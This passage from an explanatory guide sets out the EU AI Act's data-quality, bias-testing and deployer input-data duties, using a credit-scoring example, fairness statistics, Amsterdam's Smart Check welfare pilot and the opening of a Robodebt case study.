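Under point (e), a provider assesses whether the data it needs is available, sufficient and suitable. A large file may still contain too little data on some borrowers. A file of 100,000 loans with a 5% default rate contains 5,000 defaults, but if one loan in a hundred went to a self-employed borrower, only about 50 of those defaults are theirs. That is enough for a rough estimate of how often self-employed people default, but probably too few to learn whether missed payments mean something different for them. A large file may also be unsuitable. For example, a million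 mortgages may be a poor basis for judging a €3,000 consumer loan. Once the data is in place, the provider can use statistical tests to check whether it represents the lender's applicants well enough.

Point (h) covers gaps that "prevent compliance" with the Act and how the provider can address them. It is safer to also list gaps the provider considers harmless, with the reasons, because the authority may disagree, even if a narrow reading of point (h) would leave them out.

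The software company has two realistic ways to deal with the missing self-employed borrowers. It can buy more loan records, since Article 10(3) allows several datasets to meet the quality criteria in combination. Or it can exclude self-employed people from the system's intended purpose and tell the lender to assess them another way. Exclusion is cheaper but works only if the lender's software diverts those applications. If the company documents the gap without doing either, it leaves a record that it knew about the problem and sold the system anyway.

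### Writing the documentation

The provider records its findings in the technical documentation, which authorities and notified bodies can read. Annex IV of the Act calls for datasheets, where relevant, that describe the training data, where it came from, and how it was selected, labelled and cleaned. AESIA also recommends documenting each data governance measure and naming the person responsible.

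No harmonised standard yet defines what a sufficient datasheet must contain. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the European Commission has cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, but that standard covers only quality management. The draft standard on datasets, prEN 18284, is more relevant. Davenport, who leads the working group responsible for it, outlined a version with chapters on planning, raw data, labels, release, maintenance and use in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). In the meantime, providers can use the published ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality, though it carries no presumption of conformity.

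Documentation is already a weak point. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 185 people in 24 EU countries who work on machine-learning products. Asked about their problems with data, 43% named missing values and 41% a lack of documentation, ahead of privacy, incorrect values and bias. Recruitment began in November 2024 through professional contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. The same research group's interviews help explain the figures.

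Wang and Groth's interviewees said their tools recorded what had changed in a dataset but not why. Colleagues usually wrote the documentation afterwards, and accounts of the same data differed between code, notebooks and internal wikis. One data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report. Responsibility was not always clear either, and one interviewee's team thought the legal department reviewed its procedures, while the legal department thought the team controlled them. In the survey, people who worked with legal colleagues knew about 3.8 aspects of data protection on average, compared with 1.9 for the others. Collaboration may not explain the difference, since heavily regulated employers may have both more lawyers and better-informed engineers. Wang and colleagues recommend that tools capture the evidence during the work and that every aspect of data quality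 have a named owner.

Even when lawyers and engineers collaborate well, they may use the same word to mean different things. Wang and colleagues compared legal and technical definitions and found that engineers tend to pursue the highest measurable accuracy, while the law requires accuracy sufficient for the context. Engineers also often call a column relevant if it improves predictions, but the GDPR requires the data to be necessary and proportionate. An applicant's phone model could therefore improve predictions and still fail the legal test.

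The word "complete" may cause the most trouble. Engineers often check completeness by counting empty cells in each record, and 66% of the survey's respondents said they fill in missing values. Under the Act, a dataset should also cover the people on whom the system will be used. Filling every blank in the loan file would pass the engineers' check but would not add any self-employed borrowers.

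## Testing the data for gaps, errors and bias

After documenting its loan file, the software company still has to show that the data is good enough to use. Article 10(3) of the AI Act sets four requirements for training, validation and testing data, which depend on what the system is for. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and it must be complete and contain no errors "to the best extent possible". The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will assess. The European Commission's consolidated text sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements.

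The words "to the best extent possible" apply only to errors and completeness. The law does not require a company to clean 100,000 loan records perfectly, which would be impossible. Data must be relevant and sufficiently representative without that allowance, although "sufficiently" leaves room for judgement. A company that searched hard for other borrowers but found only salaried ones is therefore in a weaker position than one that checked carefully but missed some typing errors.

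### How the setting changes the answer

Under Article 10(4), the data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. Suppose the software company trained its formula on loans from one country and wants to sell it in another. Credit bureaus in the first country record missed phone bills as well as missed loan instalments, while those in the second record only instalments. Two missed payments are then a much worse sign in the second country, and a formula trained in the first would understate the risk. The training data would be unsuitable for the second country even if every record were accurate.

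Geography is the most obvious difference, but others matter too. Loans that branch staff arranged face to face may be a poor guide to people who apply by phone at midnight, even in the same town. The company should therefore write down the setting it assumes and compare the file with the lender's actual applicants on a few relevant facts, such as age, type of work and sales channel.

A group's share of the file doesn't have to match its share of applicants. If under-25s make up 12% of the lender's applicants but 4% of the file, that 4% may still amount to thousands of loans, enough for the formula to work as well for them as for anyone else. A proportional file can be worse if a small group's true share leaves too few records to train or test the formula. The company can collect more records for such a group and correct for their extra weight afterwards.

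### Justifying a figure the law does not give

A provider that writes "error rate below 2%" in its documentation needs a reason for the 2% and evidence that the file meets it.

The company can get this evidence from a sample, for example by drawing 500 loans at random and comparing each record with the bank's original papers. If 10 records are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, and the true rate probably lies between about 1% and 4%. The company can then claim that its error rate is below 4%, but not that it is below 2%. It could also check more records to get a more precise estimate.

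The company should base its error limit for each column on the harm that errors would do. To test a 2% limit for the missed-payments column, it can copy the loan file, scramble that column in a further 2% of rows, retrain the formula and count how many test applicants cross the 25% cut-off. If 0.1% do, that corresponds to 60 of the lender's 60,000 applicants a year. If 3% do, it corresponds to 1,800, and the 2% limit is too lax. The limit could be looser for a column with little influence on the result.

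An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose all the errors concern people whose names the banks spell in several ways, and these people make up a tenth of the file. Then an overall error rate of 2% means a rate of 20% for them. The company should set and check its limit for each group as well as for the whole file.

### How many people a test needs

Article 10(2)(f) requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Point (g) requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Both depend on comparing groups, and the size of the smaller group limits how reliable the comparison is.

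Suppose the test set contains 200 applicants under 25 who were creditworthy, meaning that they did repay their loans, and the system recommends refusing 15% of them. The usual formula for the margin of error, at 95% confidence, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of people. With p = 0.15 and n = 200, the margin is about 4.9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 20%. With 1,000 people, the margin falls to about 2.2 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, and the company would need about 1,225 people for a margin of two points.

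The system wrongly refuses 10% of 5,000 creditworthy older applicants, 5 percentage points less than the rate for these young applicants. With 200 young applicants, the margin of error on that gap is also about 5 points, so the result is just compatible with no difference. With 1,000, the gap lies between roughly 2.6 and 7.4 points, and the company has a problem it must deal with.

A provider that tests few people will rarely find a statistically significant bias, which creates a perverse incentive to keep tests small. Finding no significant difference is weak evidence of fairness if the test could not have detected one. A better procedure is to decide beforehand what gap would be unacceptable, say 3 points, and then collect enough records to detect it.

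Splitting groups further widens the margin of error. If 20 of the 200 are women with a migration background, the margin for them is about 16 points. A company that makes 20 such comparisons should also expect about one false alarm by chance. If it can't get more records, it should report the uncertainty to the lender, which can then have people review those applications more carefully.

### Measures of fairness, and why they conflict

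To compare groups, the company sorts test applicants into four categories, counting a recommended refusal as the "positive" result. True positives (TP) were refused and would have defaulted, false positives (FP) were refused but would have repaid, true negatives (TN) were approved and repaid, and false negatives (FN) were approved and defaulted. Many credit papers count approval as the positive result, which swaps the labels, so the documentation should state which convention it uses.

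| Measure | Formula | If it is equal across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity (also demographic parity) | (TP + FP) / everyone | The system refuses the same share of each group |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Creditworthy people run the same risk of refusal |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | A refusal is equally likely to be a mistake |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | Mistaken refusals hit the same share of each group |
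| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | The system catches the same share of future defaulters |

The 15% for under-25s above is a false positive rate. A system meets a stricter standard, equalised odds, if its true positive rate and false positive rate are both equal across groups. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead defines equalised odds by the true positive rate and the false negative rate. Those two always add up to 100%, so if one is equal across groups, the other is too. A system could therefore meet that definition while wrongly refusing one group's creditworthy members far more often.

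A small example shows why a provider cannot satisfy every measure. Of 100 older applicants, 10 would default, and of 100 younger applicants, 30 would. In both groups, the system catches 80% of future defaulters and wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy people.

| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Would default / would repay | 10 / 90 | 30 / 70 |
| Correct refusals (TP) | 8 | 24 |
| Mistaken refusals (FP) | 9 | 7 |
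| Refused in total | 17% | 31% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | 53% | 23% |
| False positive share | 9% | 7% |

The system meets equalised odds exactly. Yet the younger group can complain that it faces almost twice as many refusals, and the older group that more than half of its refusals are mistakes. Both are right. If p is the share of a group that would default, the measures are tied together:

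false positive rate = true positive rate × p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR)

If two groups have the same true positive rate and the same false discovery rate (FDR), but the default rate p is 10% in one and 30% in the other, the false positive rate has to be almost four times as high in the second group. The false positive rates can be equal only if the default rates are equal or the system never refuses anyone by mistake.

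The company therefore has to choose a main measure, and should base that choice on the harm at stake. For a lender's refusals, the false positive rate is sensible because it concerns people who are refused a loan they would have repaid. But reporting only this rate would hide the other complaints, so the company should give the lender all five measures and explain its priority. A different measure may also matter under discrimination law, because the test is whether a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and a court may start from the refusal rates.

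### Who decides which measure counts

Teodorescu and colleagues criticise the Act for leaving this open. They argue that the lack of quantifiable fairness measures creates a liability risk that deters investment, and propose a public dashboard where companies would show their measures after yearly audits. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also lists as an open question what evidence would show a sufficient effort to detect and correct bias.

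Lawmakers left much of this problem to CEN and CENELEC. Their brief from the Commission includes procedures to detect bias and proxy discrimination, in which a neutral-looking fact stands in for a protected trait. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, doubt that this can work well. They argue that a standard for every use of AI may be too vague to help or too rigid to fit, and that technical committees have little legitimacy to settle questions of value that the legislature left open. Existing international documents on bias avoid defining it directly.

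The drafting so far supports some of this. In June 2025 Davenport, whose working group also drafts the bias standard, was still asking for help with its chapter on measures of bias. The draft was made public as prEN 18283 in November 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body DIN. It covers bias from data and from design choices, and includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". If the final text builds its requirements on that phrase, the software company would still choose its own measure, and the standard would mostly govern how the company tests for bias and corrects it. Providers should prepare to defend their choice of measure.

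### Using sensitive data to find bias: Article 4a

The software company needs only ordinary personal data to compare refusals by age or sex. Ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation are special categories of personal data, and the GDPR prohibits their use unless an exception applies. A provider to which no exception applies therefore cannot check whether its system disadvantages an ethnic minority.

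The AI Act's exception for this, formerly Article 10(5), is now the wider Article 4a. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, providers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" use special categories where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct the biases that Article 10(2)(f) and (g) concern. All six of these conditions apply on top of the GDPR:

1. **No other data will do.** The provider cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
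2. **Technical protection.** Technical limits prevent reuse, and security is state of the art, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
3. **Controlled access.** Only authorised people under a duty of confidentiality see the data, and the provider documents their access.
4. **No sharing.** No other party receives or can access the data.
5. **Deletion.** The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
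6. **Reasons on record.** The provider's records of processing explain why it strictly needed these data and why others would not have sufficed.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers questions a provider can use to check conditions like these, though it cites the provision by its old article number. Do logs capture every access, so that someone would notice unauthorised viewing? Does a written procedure say when and how to delete the data? Does the record state the exact purpose, such as comparing accuracy across ethnic groups?

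The first condition takes the most work. The software company should try the alternatives and keep the results before it asks anyone about ethnicity. For example, software can find clusters of applicants whom the system treats unusually badly, even without data on who they are, and published population figures may then suggest which groups they belong to. Guessing ethnicity from surnames does not avoid the rule, because an inferred ethnicity is probably special category data too.

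The ban on sharing is a problem when the lender has the sensitive data and the company has the expertise to test it. The company can send its test program to the lender, which runs it and returns only the totals for each group. Reporting totals for very small groups needs care, since a total of one or two can identify a person.

Having to delete sensitive data after a bias test makes repeated testing difficult. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the exception assumes a provider introduces the data briefly, measures the bias and removes the data, while checks on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) must be continuous. A credit-scoring provider has a milder form of this problem each time it retrains its model. It should keep the group totals and code from each test, but it may have to ask people for their data again for the next one.

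#### Who may now rely on it

Article 4a(2) extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They too must show strict necessity and meet all six conditions, and the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination. The example lender may therefore test whether its own cut-off disadvantages an ethnic group, which the old article did not allow. The paragraph creates no obligation to look for bias.

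Recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that finding and correcting bias is a substantial public interest, and that bias can arise from what deployers do and in systems outside the high-risk list. Its example is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences and in effect excludes some groups. According to the recital, the permission should already apply, so that providers can lawfully prepare before Article 10 binds them.

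The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS had mixed views of the Commission's original proposal. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they accepted that undetected bias can be a greater danger than testing for it, and that no list of high-risk systems can be complete. But the proposal lowered the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", or to "necessary and proportionate" for the newly included organisations. The two bodies wanted strict necessity for everyone, a limit to sufficiently serious cases, and concrete examples. They also warned that the word "may" left it unclear whether the duty to examine data for bias was being extended as well.

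Lawmakers addressed most of these points. They restored strict necessity in both paragraphs, included an example in the recital, and clarified "may" by stating that there is no obligation. The limit to serious cases is looser than the EDPB and EDPS asked for, because many biases are "likely" to have some negative impact on fundamental rights. Data protection authorities will have a say in how broadly that limit is interpreted, since the two bodies regard them as the primary supervisors of any use of Article 4a.

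The standards will not help much with these judgements, so each provider has to justify its own use of the exception. Davenport's group left the exception out of its work in 2025 because it is a permission rather than a requirement, and because nobody knew how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

Few organisations have tested for bias as thoroughly or openly as the city of Amsterdam did with Smart Check, a system for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated the system with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and published the results in June 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the city had to protect applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and gave them the totals.

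Under the existing process, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures from city policy adviser Harry Bodaar in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from *MIT Technology Review*. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to investigate fewer people and find more genuine errors among them. It forecast annual savings of €2.4 million and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says the city wanted to protect recipients, who must repay any excess benefits.

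#### The data and the chosen measure

The model scored each application on 15 facts, such as assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and the developers tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postal codes. They also chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect.

Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud algorithm on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in the data. Investigators had labelled more than half of the cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. It knew the outcome only for people whom someone had already chosen to investigate.

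The city measured fairness by the false positive share because its officials wanted the burden of needless investigation to fall evenly, and they considered the false discovery rate too focused on efficiency. The choice is defensible, but the false positive share also depends on the proportion of blameless people in a group. In the example of older and younger borrowers above, it differs between the groups (9% against 7%) although every creditworthy person runs the same risk of a false positive.

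#### The first test and the correction

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for the original model were:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
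| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. Investigators appear, from the figures, to have considered about 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases worth investigating, and this difference makes the measures conflict. It is impossible to tell from the data whether the difference reflects the applicants or the investigators. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women.

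The city also measured its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. Among cases worthy of investigation, they gave those of Western applicants more weight and those of non-Western applicants less. Among the blameless cases they did the reverse. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and wrongdoing in the training data, so the retrained model was less likely to rely on characteristics associated with both. The developers could do this only because the city knew applicants' nationalities, although the model never used them. Developers still need sensitive data for testing even when they exclude it from the model.

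The correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, as intended, and internal tests put the model's accuracy 20% above that of caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, and so did the gap between full-time parents and others. The city had not checked parents at all. A model cannot treat groups equally on every measure at once, but a more accurate one could still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the point when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

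#### Objections before the live pilot

Outside reviewers, including the consultancy Deloitte, approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to the work because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and it considered the intrusion disproportionate. The developers responded by dropping age and other variables, but went ahead. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting for nationality would not ensure fairness for, say, women with a migration background, and that such unfairness would be hard to notice.

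The city still had reasons for confidence, which it recorded in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the national Algorithm Register. According to its analysis, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. One employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would decide, and staff would be trained to guard against automation bias.

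#### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Investigations mostly increased, and their chance of finding something barely changed. Lighthouse suspects that the 0.56 threshold was too low, as one would expect for a model trained on a file in which more than half the cases were suspect. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones.

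The city's own account, on its research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, is less damning. It says the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, which matters for any comparison between the model and the caseworkers.

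Statistical uncertainty may explain part of the disagreement. If the 1,600 applications were split evenly between men and women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. That 2.2-point gap has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could be due to chance. Under those assumptions, "biased against women" and "inconclusive" would both be fair descriptions. The journalists' figures also have limits, because the city could not exactly reproduce its earlier split between training and test data.

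In November 2023 de Zwart recommended ending the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it needed the system. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure it could prevent discrimination. The council agreed in April 2024. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

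#### What each side concluded

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, objects that ending the pilot was also a decision, because it returned applicants to a process that the city's own analysis had found biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

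De Zwart thinks no test could have made the idea acceptable, because the city should not use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He would rather the city built a system to find people who are entitled to benefits but don't apply. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, thinks the protocols hid political questions, such as what counts as bias, that elected representatives should have settled first. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, doubts that technical corrections can rule out discrimination and would rather address its causes.

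Berkers and Chen make the stronger argument about consistency, but that does not mean the city should have kept the model, which had not yet shown any clear benefit to weigh against its risks. Under the AI Act, a provider in the same position would at least have to record the reversal and act on it before selling the system.

Amsterdam has since begun to address bias among its own staff. In a 2024 letter to the council (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*), Groot Wassink accepted that everyone has biases and announced a trial of random checks alongside those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would also provide outcomes for people nobody had suspected, which the 3,400 past investigations could not.

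## Checking the input data while the system is in use

Amsterdam's corrected welfare model did well on old applications, but its bias reversed on new ones. Tests before release can only use data the provider already has. After the software company sells its scoring system, each result depends on the data the lender feeds into it, and the AI Act makes the lender responsible for part of that data.

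### What the lender answers for

Article 26(4), as given in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the deployer to ensure that input data is "relevant and sufficiently representative" in view of the system's intended purpose, but only "to the extent the deployer exercises control over the input data". Relevance can be judged for a single application. For example, if the software company trained the formula on income after tax, the lender should not enter income before tax. Representativeness is harder to apply, because one applicant can't represent anyone else. The sensible reading is that the lender's applications as a whole should come from the kinds of people for whom the provider built and tested the system.

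Article 26(4) does not mention errors. Missed payments are the right kind of data even when they belong to a stranger, and one mistaken file hardly changes the overall mix of applicants. The lender could therefore arguably comply with Article 26(4) and still refuse the woman on a false record. The GDPR partly fills this gap by requiring organisations to keep personal data accurate. Article 26(1) also helps because it requires deployers to follow a system's instructions for use, so any input check the provider includes in them becomes the lender's duty.

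AESIA goes further, reading Article 26(4) as requiring a deployer that controls input data to take the same data governance measures as the provider. This reading fits poorly with the text, which names only two of the many qualities and practices in Article 10. The European Commission may clarify the point, since the German technology association VDE said in its February overview, *Obligations for deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that it expected guidelines on some deployer duties during the year.

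### Data from a bureau, a sensor or the applicant

Several parties usually share control of a piece of input data, so the lender needs to know which part is its own.

| Source | What others control | What the deployer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | Which debts and missed payments the bureau records, and how fast it corrects them | Which bureau and fields it uses, how it matches applicants to files, how old a file may be |
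| Sensor, such as a hospital monitor | The manufacturer's design and the sensor's accuracy when new | Where staff place it, when they calibrate or replace it, what they do when the signal fails |
| Applicant | The answers, including whether they are honest | The wording and units of each question, the evidence it asks for, the chance to correct a mistake |

In the woman's case, the bureau may have put a stranger's missed payments in her file. Or the lender may have searched by name alone and retrieved the wrong file, even though the bureau's files were correct. The second mistake is clearly within the lender's control. The lender could prevent many such errors by also matching on date of birth and address, and by showing applicants the missed payments on file before scoring them.

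A lender that tries to reduce its duty by leaving everything to the bureau has still chosen the bureau and the fields, and it could have used the contract to require notice of any change in how the bureau counts.

### What the provider must specify

The list of mandatory instructions in the European Commission's *Article 13*, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, includes specifications for the input data "when appropriate". The provider must also state the expected accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, and any maintenance the system needs, including how often. For the missed-payments field, a usable specification might read:

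- **Meaning:** loan instalments more than 30 days late in the past 24 months, excluding phone bills and rent.
- **Permitted values:** whole numbers from 0 to 24.
- **Missing data:** no score, and never a zero in place of a blank.
- **Age:** a bureau file no more than 30 days old.
- **People:** employees and pensioners only.
- **Expected values:** the share of test applicants with no missed payments, with one, and with two or more.

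The lender never sees the old loans, so without the last item it can't tell whether its own applicants differ from those borrowers. Article 13 also mentions "any other relevant information" about the training, validation and testing data, which gives the lender a basis for requesting these figures. The words "when appropriate" leave the provider some discretion, so the lender should ask for the figures before signing the contract.

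### Six checks, in order

The order of the checks matters because later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, if a column mixes monthly and yearly incomes, a drift calculation on it would mostly measure the inconsistent units.

| Check | Sign of trouble | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range | Text in a number field, or debts of 540% of income | Hold the application and get the correct figure |
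| Missing values | Blanks, or a sudden rise in zeros | Request the data again and don't score without it |
| Change of meaning | An average that jumps overnight, or a supplier's notice of a new definition | Convert the field to the old definition, or stop using the system for these applications until the provider has retested it |
| People outside the intended population | A type of applicant the instructions exclude, or a combination of facts that was rare in testing | Have a person assess the application without the score |
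| Drift | Shares of applicants that move away from the expected ones | Find the cause, then check accuracy for each group |
| Feedback | Earlier decisions that alter the facts in later applications | Identify the affected fields and ask the provider to retest |

Range checks often catch a mistake in one direction only. Take an applicant who earns €2,000 a month, pays €900 a month on debts and really has missed two payments. If she types her monthly income into a field for yearly income, her debt payments appear to be 540% of her income, and the software stops the application. If she types her yearly income of €24,000 into a field for monthly income, they appear to be under 4%. That is plausible, so the software accepts it, and her estimated chance of default falls from 38% to 21%, below the 25% cut-off. AESIA distinguishes syntactic accuracy, where a value has the right form, from semantic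 accuracy, where it is true. The stranger's two missed payments have the right form but are not true of the applicant.

Missing values cause the most harm when software hides them. If the bureau's connection fails and the lender's software enters zero missed payments, the same applicant's estimate drops to 11%. During such a failure, every applicant looks like a reliable payer, so staff may notice only that approvals have risen.

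A change in what a value means is harder to see. Suppose the bureau starts to count late phone bills as missed payments. A man spends 30% of his income on debts and has one late instalment and one late phone bill. His estimate rises from 17% to 31%, and the system recommends refusal. Every value in his file is valid. The lender could ask the bureau for a fixed set of test records and run them through the connection each week. If the same records return different values, the bureau has changed something.

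Exclusions also need to be checked against people's actual circumstances, because people don't always describe themselves using the provider's categories. A courier who works through an app may tick "employed" although his income varies like that of a self-employed person. Irregular deposits on his bank statements would be a reason to send the file for human review.

### Measuring drift with the population stability index

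Drift is a change, after release, in the data that reaches a system or in what the data predicts. Credit modellers commonly look for it with the population stability index. They divide applicants into bands and compare the actual share in each band (a) with the expected share (e):

index = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the software company supplied expected shares for debts as a percentage of income, and the lender counts last month's 5,000 applications.

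| Debts as a share of income | e | a | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.4055 | 0.0608 |
| 20% to 40% | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.2231 | 0.0223 |
| Over 40% | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.2877 | 0.0144 |

The index is about 0.098. Modellers usually treat anything under 0.1 as stable, so a monitoring screen would show no alarm. Yet the share of applicants in the lowest band has grown by half. Chance can't explain this, because with 5,000 applications it would rarely move that share by more than about 1.3 percentage points.

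The result also depends on where the modeller draws the bands. Suppose the whole increase comes from people with debts under 10% of income, whose share has risen from 0.10 to 0.25, while the share between 10% and 20% has stayed at 0.20. With four bands instead of three, the index for the same 5,000 people is 0.174, well above the alarm level. One possible cause is that a large bank has stopped reporting its loans to the bureau, so its customers' debts no longer appear in their files. The system would then approve loans that some applicants cannot afford.

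A change in a small group may barely affect the index for all applicants. If 2% of all applicants moved from the lowest band to the highest, the index would be only 0.003, even if that 2% were all the lender's self-employed applicants. Calculating the index for that group alone helps, but 100 people spread over ten bands would produce an index of around 0.09 by chance. The lender should use fewer bands for small groups and combine several months of data.

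The index also cannot detect a change in what the input data predict. If unemployment rises, people with the same debts and payment records may default more often, while the index for every input stays near zero. Only repayment results would show the change, and they take months or years to arrive. The index can also miss a slow change in the inputs if the lender compares each month's data with the previous month's instead of the provider's original figures.

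The AI Act sets no threshold for drift, so an index of 0.098 doesn't establish whether the lender complies. An index of 0.3 can occur without harm, for example when an advertising campaign brings in many new customers whom the system scores accurately. The lender should use the index to decide where to look first and also investigate any single band that moves by several points.

### Outputs that return as inputs

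Article 10(2)(f) requires providers to look for bias especially where "outputs influence inputs for future operations", but the lender is better placed to notice when this happens. Suppose the woman whose file lists a stranger's missed payments is refused and takes a more expensive loan elsewhere, which raises her debts from 45% to 60% of income. The bureau then corrects her file. When she applies again, her estimated chance of default is 14% instead of the 11% it would have been without the mistake, because she still has the extra debt.

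The lender can test for this by comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off. Applicants at 24% and 26% are nearly identical when they apply, so if those who come back a year later have very different scores, the decision has probably contributed to the difference. Some traces are easy to remove, such as the record of the lender's own credit check, which some scoring systems count against an applicant. AESIA also recommends applying the data governance measures to any output that feeds another model, such as credit scores the lender passes to a system that decides which late payers to call first.

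### When to suspend the system

Most problems can be handled without suspending the system. The lender can hold one application, or have staff assess the applicants whose data comes from a faulty source. If it can't identify the affected applications, it should stop using the scores, and someone must already have the authority to order that.

Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend use of the system if it has reason to consider that using it according to its instructions may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The special rule for regulated financial institutions mentions only monitoring, so a bank should assume that it still has to suspend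 use and notify.

Suspending the system does not help people it has already assessed. If the lender discovers that the bureau changed its definition three weeks ago, the system will have recommended about 690 refusals since then. The lender should rescore those applications from its logs and write to anyone whose result changes.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government pursued hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients for debts that many of them did not owe. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the report's overview.

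#### How the calculation worked

Recipients declared their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had actually earned in that fortnight. The tax office had employers' figures, often only for a whole year. The Department of Human Services compared the two and told recipients to explain any discrepancy online. If they did not, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and treated any income above the permitted amount as proof of overpayment.

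Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, a total of A$26,000, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half. He correctly reports no income while on benefits. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and finds A$1,000 of apparently undeclared income in each of those fortnights. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, it wrongly calculates that he owes A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. The scheme could add a 10% penalty. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student payment.

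#### The checks that disappeared

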